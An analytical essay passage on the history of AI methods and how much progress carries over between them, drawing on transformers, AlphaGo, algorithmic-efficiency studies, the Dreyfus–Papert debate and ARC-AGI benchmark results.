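In early 2014, a typical neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks. One compressed the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other produced the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences badly because so much had to fit into the list. Later that year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to the recurrent networks to fix this. Attention let the second network use every word of the original, weighted by its relevance to the next word of the translation. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence and kept the attention, creating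 the transformer.

"Attention Is All You Need" reused much more than attention from earlier work. Residual connections, which let a signal skip over a layer, came from image recognition. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a sensible range, came from work on recurrent networks. The procedure for splitting rare words into pieces began in 1994 as a way to compress files, and recurrent translation systems had already adopted it. The paper also used the same public translation data as its predecessors. The main thing it dropped was the LSTM's gates, which control what the network remembers and forgets at each step.

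### Ideas that came back

Tree search is older than any of these changes. A program examines its possible moves, the replies to each and so on, and picks the branch that looks best. Arthur Samuel's draughts program did this in the 1950s. Go has far more possible moves than draughts, and it is hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game. In 2006 Rémi Coulom published Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position partly by playing the game out from there many times with random or simple moves.

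Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined this search with deep learning. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. The program's strength still depended heavily on search. In 2017 DeepMind rated the network of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, at about 3,055 Elo points without search, and the full system at 5,185. A player rated 400 points higher than their opponent should win about ten games for every loss.

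Reinforcement learning has made a similar return with LLMs. It needs some early successes to reinforce, and a system with no prior training may never stumble on a correct answer to a hard problem. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work on LLMs because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. So progress with one method can make an older one useful again, but the benefit doesn't appear until somebody combines them.

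Here is a rough judgement of how much of each old method carried over:

| Change | Ideas | Tools | Data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistical learning | Some | Few | Almost none | Some |
| Perceptrons to backpropagation | Most | Almost none | Little | Few |
| Image features to deep learning | Few | Some | Nearly all | Most |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Most | Most | Nearly all | Nearly all |

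Data and people carried over far better in the two later changes, perhaps because AI had grown into a large field with shared data sets, or because the changes were smaller. A move to LeCun's world models would resemble those later changes. Sutton's agent would have little use for today's data, so a move to it looks more like the step from perceptrons to backpropagation.

The record probably overstates how much usually transfers, because histories of AI focus on methods that led to later work and give little space to research that didn't.

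### Kuhn loss

A new method can also be worse than the old one at some things. Philosophers of science use the term "Kuhn loss" for something a field could explain or do before a change but not after it. For example, chemists in the 18th century explained why metals are alike by saying that they all contained phlogiston, a substance thought to escape during burning. The oxygen theory explained burning better, but for a long time it couldn't explain why metals are alike.

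AI has lost several useful properties when its methods changed. A doctor could ask Mycin the reason for a question, and it would display the rule it was using. Nobody can get an equally reliable account from a deep network. Rosenblatt's learning rule came with a proof that it would find suitable weights whenever they existed, but training by backpropagation has no such guarantee. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar loss in the move from classical statistical learning to deep learning. The older models were simple enough for theory to predict how well they would do on new data, whereas deep learning has relatively few theories of this kind.

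These losses matter if general AI needs what the field gave up. For example, Yarrow lists reliability as an unsolved problem, and a system is easier to make reliable when people can trace and check its steps. But Mycin could explain its reasoning only because it did so little, and its builders never found a way to keep that property in a system with broad abilities, so the field lost it only in narrow systems. Nguyen also sees the loss as partly reversible, because developers now connect LLMs to external tools that are more predictable.

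Kuhn losses are easy to miss because a change of method also changes how researchers judge progress. Dotan and Milli argue this about model types, such as neural networks or support vector machines. Researchers who commit to a model type work on the problems it might solve, build the tools it needs and come to prefer the conditions in which it does well. Deep learning does best with plenty of data and compute, while other methods can often beat it on small data sets. After 2012, researchers increasingly tested all methods under the conditions that suited deep learning.

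ImageNet's influence fits this account. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, a better-established competition, had 20 classes and about 20,000 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and nearly 1.5 million images. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won four other vision competitions with deep networks in 2011 and 2012, but none of these wins had nearly as much effect as AlexNet's ImageNet victory in 2012. Dotan and Milli conclude that AlexNet's victory can't show on its own that deep learning is better, because treating ImageNet as the decisive test assumes that methods should be compared using lots of data and compute.

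The choice of ImageNet as a test favoured deep learning, but deep learning also did well on tasks with less data. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and gave them to a simple support vector machine. This combination beat specialised systems on several recognition tasks with much smaller data sets. Deep learning had become the better choice even for many people with little data, provided that somebody else had already trained a network on a large data set.

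Still, the argument is a reason to be careful with any comparison across a change of method. If a new method brings its own tests, scores on them will rise quickly, and perhaps nobody will check whether the new method can still do what the old one did.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton thinks there is a pattern in what survives. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His argument goes like this:

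1. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Later it stops helping, and it can even hold research back.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit ever more compute.

Sutton gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. AlphaGo is an especially good one. The original system learned from about 30 million positions in games between people. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

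Chess is a less convincing example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a huge search, but it evaluated positions using thousands of features that engineers had set or tuned with help from grandmasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that successful networks also contain plenty of human design. A convolutional network, for instance, checks for the same patterns everywhere in an image because its designers knew that an object remains the same object wherever it appears.

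If Sutton is right, the advances most likely to carry over to the next method are chips, software for training on many chips at once, and general procedures such as gradient descent and tree search. Hand-written instructions for chatbots and the big conditional inside Claude Code would not carry over, just as Mycin's rules did not. So LLM research would transfer well where it makes compute more useful, but poorly where it adds human knowledge.

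It isn't clear which side the training text belongs on. An LLM uses enormous amounts of compute, but it uses them to absorb what people have written. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that LLMs fit both descriptions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. The earlier changes suggest separating knowledge in the form of rules from knowledge in the form of examples. Most rule bases fell out of use with expert systems, but people kept using labelled photos and translated sentences after the original methods were replaced. A method that learns from examples can use anyone's examples if they are the right kind.

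Whether Sutton's lesson applies also depends on the time scale. Human knowledge usually helps at first, so the first general AI could use it, even if a system that relies less on it would replace that AI ten years later. And we can't use the lesson to pick methods in advance. Many general methods that could use more compute never got good results from it, and we know which ones did only from seeing their results.

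### Stepping stones

Image recognition uses graphics cards, which were developed to render graphics, and chatbots use attention, which was developed for machine translation. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, for example, but the people who developed vacuum tubes were working on things like radio. Someone trying to build a computer in 1850 who supported only research that looked like computing would not have supported research on vacuum tubes.

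Stanley and Lehman support this with an experiment in which a program evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One search favoured controllers that finished closest to the exit, and the other favoured those that finished somewhere new, regardless of the exit. In a hard maze with dead ends near the exit, the first search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs and the second in 39.

Optimists can argue that an advance may help lead to general AI even if it works very differently. Critics may call LLMs irrelevant because they don't work like a mind, but vacuum tubes don't work like a computer either, and a useful step may not look useful until somebody takes the next one.

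But critics of LLMs can use the same argument. LLMs resemble general AI more than any earlier system did, since they can talk about almost anything. Stanley and Lehman give us a reason not to be impressed by that resemblance. A field that puts most of its money into whatever scores highest is behaving like the search that got stuck near the exit.

The argument rules out a bad reason on each side but doesn't settle the question. It also doesn't show how many steps turn out to be useful, and most inventions that don't look like a computer never helped anyone build one. The experimenters designed their maze to be deceptive, but research isn't always deceptive. For example, the people who developed backpropagation wanted machines that learn, and they succeeded in making them.

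### Measuring where the gains came from

Histories like these show which ideas survived but not how much each one contributed. We have better evidence for LLMs. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that algorithmic progress had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced this gain.

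The experiments started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the savings were small. A newer way to represent word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its sum, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers before each processing step instead of after it.

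Multiplying such savings overstates the total. The savings from four of the changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. When they went all the way back to an LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured difference was 7.9. They suggest this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Putting back one old part at a time therefore makes each new part look more valuable than it was. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that the optimiser Adam helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used a different optimiser.

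This left thousands of the 22,000 unexplained, so they checked whether some innovations save more at larger scales. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with the old components, in sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each family they fitted a curve of the form

**loss = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)**

where C is the training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α says how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and only 0.067 for the LSTM.

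The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer one's advantage stays about the same at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so it falls further behind as both get more compute. If an LSTM needs compute C to reach some loss and a transformer needs C/f to reach the same loss, then f, the transformer's advantage, is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. This means f roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, f was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one.

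Another change that saves more compute at larger scales is training on more data relative to the size of the model. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

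Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to a typical large training run of 2023, with these results:

| Change | Factor saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply. The smaller changes include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word and contribute a factor of 2, a figure taken from other studies. This total and Ho's estimate still differ by a factor of about 6.5.

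### What a few large changes mean for cumulative progress

If these results are right, most of the rise in efficiency came from one idea, which became more valuable because companies kept buying more compute. The steady rise would then not be evidence of a steady stream of ideas, each adding to the last. Gundlach and colleagues show that the trend can mislead because it depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

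One problem with the family-tree picture of progress is that a new method doesn't inherit the transformer's 352-fold advantage over LSTMs in compute efficiency. If the new method improves more slowly with compute, it will lose that advantage, however many earlier ideas it uses. Small improvements don't transfer reliably either, because their value depends on the rest of the system.

Compute carries over from one method to the next, and it may also make the next method easier to find. An idea like the transformer can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a field with little compute could test it and then abandon it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what would happen if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With today's compute, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would soon notice. The invention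 of the transformer may therefore have brought general AI only a little closer, even if it cut the compute needed by a factor of hundreds.

The total gain is also much smaller if compute is held fixed. In figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, the gain between 2017 and 2025 was a factor of 21,400 with the compute that companies actually used. Forethought reports that it would have been 155 with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and most of that came from the transformer. There may be more large changes of this kind than the study found. Later work suggests that mixture-of-experts models save a factor of 7 to 20 at large scales, instead of a constant 2.

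### Doubts about the estimate

The experiments used models thousands of times smaller than those the conclusions are about. Ho, whose estimate the study set out to explain, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study extrapolates "heroically" across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured losses at small scale held fixed. The two large changes still account for most of the total in each case, so the finding that gains are concentrated is much more reliable than the total itself.

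The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain design that researchers could have built in 2012, left out later variants such as xLSTM, and acknowledge that better tuning might improve its curve. Since xLSTM keeps up with transformers in Beck's comparisons, recurrence itself can't account for the gap of 352. Redesigned recurrent networks must be able to use some of what made transformers scale well. This supports the idea that progress transfers between methods, though nobody published the redesign until 2024.

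A bigger omission is that the study didn't test the effect of better data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

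The result most relevant to transfer is that the gains from better text and better recipes were largely independent. Better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones, and adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. So the work of cleaning up text stayed useful when the recipe changed. However, all seven recipes were transformers, so the experiment covers only small changes of method.

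Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Much of it went into making large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Careful filtering probably also matters less for large models, since they have the capacity to learn from worse text. Their study and Gundlach's therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after the LSTM had fallen out of use, and both studies found only modest gains at small scale from later changes to the transformer.

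Steven Byrnes similarly thinks, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), that changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He applies this view to nanochat, a small public LLM that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to fitting the software to the machines. He stresses that he isn't an expert on LLM training and that the split is only a plausible guess.

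How much progress transfers would depend on the next method. If his guess is right, a method that learned from text on the same chips could keep the gains from hardware and data, a factor of 48, even with a completely new learning algorithm. A method that learned from its own experience could keep the factor of 6 from hardware, but most of the work on text would be useless to it.

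## The first-step fallacy and what test scores can show

A method can become thousands of times more efficient and still never reach general AI. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for the inference that a method will reach the goal because it has had early success. The term comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who helped pioneer machine translation in the early 1950s and then lost faith in it.

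### From machine translation to the monkey

Asia Times (2020) quotes Bar-Hillel's best-known example. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." People know that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit into the kind you write with. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need the same knowledge, and therefore a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called that idea "utterly chimerical". He also complained that researchers and their sponsors were holding out for perfect translation when they could already have had a useful, partly automatic system.

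Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports his general point that the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well. When a computer does something new, even badly, people assume a few more improvements will perfect it.

At a conference in 1967, Bar-Hillel used chess as an example. He said that if a program plays the first six or seven moves well, we can't conclude that it will play the rest of the game well. The day before, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had told the same audience about a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt that supposedly played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted on stage that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It made textbook moves within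 a second or so until move ten, when he deliberately chose a move that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible mistake.

Chess turned out to be a bad example for Bar-Hillel. Programs that searched through possible moves, as Greenblatt's did, kept improving on faster machines until Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later. Translation is a better example. Today's LLMs handle his toy box example easily, but they learned to do so from huge amounts of text, and hardly anything in them comes from the dictionaries and grammar rules of the 1950s. The early methods led to later success in chess but not in translation, and it would have been hard to tell from the early results which field had the right approach.

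The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then also at MIT, made the objection famous. In 1965 he described a pattern in AI of quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the Moon. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (White, 2019) takes a later version, in which the climber is a monkey, from a 2007 article by Dreyfus, who credited the joke to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

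Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, could also point to failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem, but neither had happened by 1972.

Dreyfus thought the obstacle was that people notice at once what matters in a situation, while a program has to find the relevant facts among everything it has stored. The forum post *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing* describes a 1958 meeting in Teddington, England, where Bar-Hillel had already raised the same difficulty. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had presented a plan for a program that would use stored facts to work out, for example, how to get to the airport. Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all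 the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

By 2012 Dreyfus was arguing that there was no reason to think AI research was making progress towards real intelligence, or even that a machine could have it. Climbing a hill, he wrote, gives no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the objection to more recent systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

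### What the argument establishes

The objection has a modest version, which goes like this:

1. A method now does part of what general AI would have to do, or does it badly.
2. Researchers usually solve the easy parts of a problem first.
3. The hard parts may include an obstacle that the method can't overcome, and early results wouldn't reveal it.
4. So early success doesn't guarantee that the method will reach general AI.

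All of this is reasonable. But people who repeat the joke about the monkey often want to say that work on the method contributes nothing, and for that they need two more premises:

5. The obstacle really exists, and the method can't overcome it.
6. Work on a method that can't reach general AI doesn't bring general AI any closer.

Premises 5 and 6 don't follow from the first four. Premise 5 needs a separate argument about a particular method. Dreyfus had one, but his main target was programs that follow explicit rules, and it is much less clear that his argument applies to networks that learn from examples. Premise 6 conflicts with the history of AI. Perceptrons couldn't do what Rosenblatt hoped, yet backpropagation reused their central idea. In the earlier formula, the first-step fallacy is a reason not to set q, the chance that general AI uses the current method, too high, but it has no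 bearing on the transfer t or the diversion d.

Bar-Hillel kept the two conclusions separate. At Teddington he allowed that McCarthy might have paved the way for a first step by developing a powerful programming language. He objected only to the claim that McCarthy was well on the way to a solution. That was a good judgement, since AI researchers used the language, Lisp, for decades, including for many programs unrelated to McCarthy's plan.

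Even the modest conclusion is easy to overstate. Early success doesn't guarantee arrival, but it can still be evidence. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of being able to go all the way, and that every such method passes a certain early test. If half of all dead ends pass the test too, a pass raises the chance to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

If 95% of dead ends pass, it raises the chance only to

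0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 21%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how likely a dead end would have been to produce any impressive result. Playing chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but dead ends could pass that test too, because a program could beat everyone at chess and be unable to do anything else.

### Two curves with the same beginning

Another way to look for dead ends is to watch whether progress slows down. Let 1 be the level of general AI and let x be the effort that researchers have put in. Two methods improve like this:

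**Low ceiling: 0.6(1 − e^(−0.1x))**

**High ceiling: 1.5(1 − e^(−0.04x))**

The first can never get above 0.6, however much effort goes in, while the second could eventually approach 1.5, well beyond general AI. Both start with a slope of 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1 = 1.5 × 0.04).

| Effort x | Low ceiling | High ceiling | How far the first is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.115 | 5.7% |
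| 5 | 0.236 | 0.272 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.379 | 0.495 | 23.3% |
| 27.5 | 0.562 | 1.00 | 43.9% |

At x = 2 the difference is under 6%, which is smaller than the error in many AI tests. Someone with data only up to that point couldn't tell which method they had, although one reaches general AI at about x = 27.5 and the other never does.

The gap is easy to see by x = 10, but only because we know both curves. Researchers have one method and one set of results. However long they wait, they can draw a curve that fits all the results so far and soon flattens. They can also draw one that fits just as well and keeps rising, so they can't use the trend to rule out a ceiling until progress has passed it.

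To find a method's ceiling early, we need to understand how the method works. The proof that transformers can't track the swapped cups in a single pass gives us some of that understanding. But such knowledge is hard to use, because transformers can get around this limit just by writing down intermediate steps.

The goal can also turn out to be further away than it looked. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, argues that some problems become apparent only gradually. Self-driving cars did well in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but 16 years later they still weren't ready for general use. By then they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel and had run into problems that few people had predicted. Protesters put traffic cones on the cars' hoods to confuse them, and one car drove into wet concrete and stopped there. The post predicts that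 general AI will likewise recede as we approach it.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but it also counts against the idea that early steps contribute nothing. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can get far enough to encounter a fire engine. If researchers can discover later obstacles only by overcoming earlier ones, the early work was necessary even though it made the goal look further away.

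Self-driving cars have since done better than the post might suggest. By 2025 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, though its rival Cruise had given up its robotaxis in 2024. Waymo's approach took a long time, but it worked. LLMs may be different, because a self-driving car only has to drive, and the post argues that LLM successes are too much alike. Most of the tasks in which AI had overtaken people needed neither background information nor a long process of revision. The post compares this to winning four tennis tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't mean that you will soon win the Tour de France.

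### Papert's aeroplane and Brooks's rocket

Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus's 1965 attack in a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. The memo is very rude in places. Papert reports with pleasure that Dreyfus, who had mocked chess programs, lost badly to Greenblatt's program in a game Papert had arranged. But Papert also makes a serious argument about how to measure progress.

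Dreyfus judged each project by how intelligent its product looked. Papert thought this was like judging researchers in aerodynamics by their ability to fly. The Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds, and nobody watching could see one of their great contributions, which was to give up on an inherently stable aircraft and build one that the pilot could control. Similarly, Papert valued Greenblatt's program less for its chess than for its design, which made it easy for programmers to understand and change. He thought the editing and debugging tools behind it were progress too.

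Papert gives another example from robotics. Dreyfus had pointed out that a robot took minutes to pick up a block, and doubted that such a machine could ever play ping-pong. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because programs for it were easier to write and change. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, but Papert adds that this didn't matter either, because the experiment wasn't about speed.

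Papert then separates four kinds of barrier that might stop a research programme:

- Turing barriers, which no finite machine can overcome
- theory barriers, which come from what we don't yet understand
- economic barriers, such as too little money for programming or memory
- people barriers, meaning too few talented people with the right knowledge and interest

He believed that intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and the main barriers were shortages of money and people. If he was right, the failures of small experiments in the 1960s showed very little, and a boom in one method could help other methods a lot, because the extra money and trained people could move between methods. A boom would help much less if the main barrier were theoretical.

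Papert's reply could defend almost any research programme, because if the products don't matter and outsiders can't see the real progress, it is hard to say what failure would look like. Papert was also too confident. According to Forbes, he suggested at the 1967 conference that anyone who couldn't program a computer to do a task within a year or two had only themselves to blame. In 1973 the Lighthill report, an official British review, was very pessimistic about AI's prospects, and funding fell sharply.

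Rodney Brooks accepts the comparison with flight but likens general AI to reaching the Moon. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post from about 2020, he compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects it to transform the economy as aeroplanes did, and to keep improving for decades. But no improvement to an aeroplane will take it to the Moon, because that requires a rocket, which works on different principles. Brooks does allow that the technologies are "not completely disjoint".

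He adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. If Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, gravity at the surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough to say whether such rockets could reach the Moon. Brooks thinks we know as little about general AI today. He says he held his view first and looked for an analogy afterwards, so the analogy explains his view but isn't evidence for it.

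But suppose the analogy is right. Aeroplanes can't fly to the Moon, yet the aircraft industry did a lot to get people there. NASA grew out of NACA, an American agency founded in 1915 to study aeroplanes, and took over its laboratories and engineers. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman, which made fighter planes for the navy, built the lunar lander. Neil Armstrong had been a test pilot. The central idea came from outside the industry, since the rocket engines owed much more to German missiles than to aeroplanes, but the industry supplied many of the people, factories and testing methods. In this analogy q is zero and t is well above zero. Brooks's analogy is therefore a good argument against expecting LLMs to become general AI, but it gives little reason to doubt that they bring it closer.

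A reader commented under his post that only empty space lies between Earth and the Moon, but many useful systems may lie between today's AI and human-level AI. Some of these could encourage people to build longer ladders, and others could be parts of the rocket.

| Comparison | What would have to be true of AI | Effect of the early work |
|---|---|---|
| A monkey in a tree | The method has a low ceiling, and nothing from it is useful elsewhere | None, or a delay |
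| Aeroplanes and the Moon | The method has a low ceiling, but people, tools and some ideas carry over | General AI comes closer by another method |
| The flight at Kitty Hawk | The basic principle is right, and the rest is engineering | General AI comes closer by the same method |

The monkey analogy fits LLMs worst, because their critics' own designs reuse chips, gradient descent and, in LeCun's case, even transformers. The analogy may also be wrong about monkeys, since many biologists think that grasping hands and forward-facing eyes, both of which astronauts need, evolved in primates that lived in trees. Choosing between the aeroplane and Kitty Hawk analogies is much harder, because it depends on the limit of what LLMs can do.

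### When ability appears only at the end

If a method's early success doesn't show that it will lead to general AI, its early failure may not rule that out either. Papert remarks that in a sense "a little intelligence is not intelligence at all but stupidity". Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component hypothesis, described earlier, rests on a similar idea.

They expect an unfinished general AI to do badly on tests because its components need one another's help when they get stuck. A planner that has to consider every possible action soon has too many to check. A memory of similar situations can shorten the list, but only if something picks out which of its millions of entries matter now, and that depends on the plan. Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy.

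In a simple model of how this would affect test scores, a system needs ten components, all of the same quality p, and its general ability is the product of their qualities, p¹⁰.

| Quality of each component | General ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

Researchers who raise every component from 50% to 80% have done more than half of the remaining work, but the system's ability rises from almost nothing to only about a tenth of the goal. Someone who tests only the whole system would see a flat line for years and then a sudden rise. The two curves in the previous example had the opposite shape, with quick gains at the start, so we can't tell from a steep or flat start how much of the work is done.

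Testing components separately can show progress within one project, but it can't show which project is ahead, because different designs have different components. It will also make a component look worse than it is if that component needs the others to do its job.

Still, a better measure sometimes reveals progress that looked hidden. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo studied abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large language models, such as arithmetic with several digits. The tests had counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets five digits right with a probability of about p⁵, which stays near zero while p is low and then rises steeply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. Goertzel's hidden progress might be measurable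 too, if somebody found a similar way to give partial credit.

LLMs also fit the hypothesis poorly. By the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 couldn't store new long-term memories at all, but it was useful for a huge range of tasks. Either broad ability doesn't require all the parts, or GPT-5's ability isn't the kind Goertzel meant. His hypothesis may still be true of general AI, but anyone who uses it to explain poor results has to offer other evidence that the project is working.

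### A test meant to catch dead ends

A system can pass many AI tests even if its method is a dead end for general AI. Mitchell notes that by 2021 the best systems had beaten the human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". These tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named for, though headlines announced that computers were better than people at reading. Systems could also often find shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell has described a network that learned to tell photos with animals from photos without them by looking for blurred backgrounds, which appear in animal photos because photographers focus on the animal.

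The names of the tests make this worse. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the warning to tests. If "General Language Understanding Evaluation" had been called G0034, fewer people would have thought that a high score meant general understanding.

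Chollet, whose plan to combine neural networks with program search was described earlier, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to avoid this problem. He argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce skill by training a system on enough data. His puzzles are meant to measure how well a system learns something it hasn't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill in every closed shape, and another to continue a line until it hits a wall. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and every puzzle has a different rule.

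LLMs were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. When Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, they said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that LLMs couldn't adapt to simple problems outside their training. Six months later an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7%. ARC Prize, now a foundation, has since released two harder tests, and its published results show the same pattern on both:

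| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and loses points for wasting moves. People can solve all the games. Between the two scores in the table, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026.

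The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Since the model is the same in both cases, some of the ability that the higher score measures depends on the software around it, which makes it harder to say what has improved.

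### Two readings of the scores

One reading is that work on LLMs achieved what critics had said it couldn't. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles for its official scores out of public view, so a model can't have earned those scores simply by memorising published answers. The top systems are general models that also write code and answer questions, whereas earlier leaders in the competition were programs written for these puzzles. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-3, whose games look quite different from the original grids.

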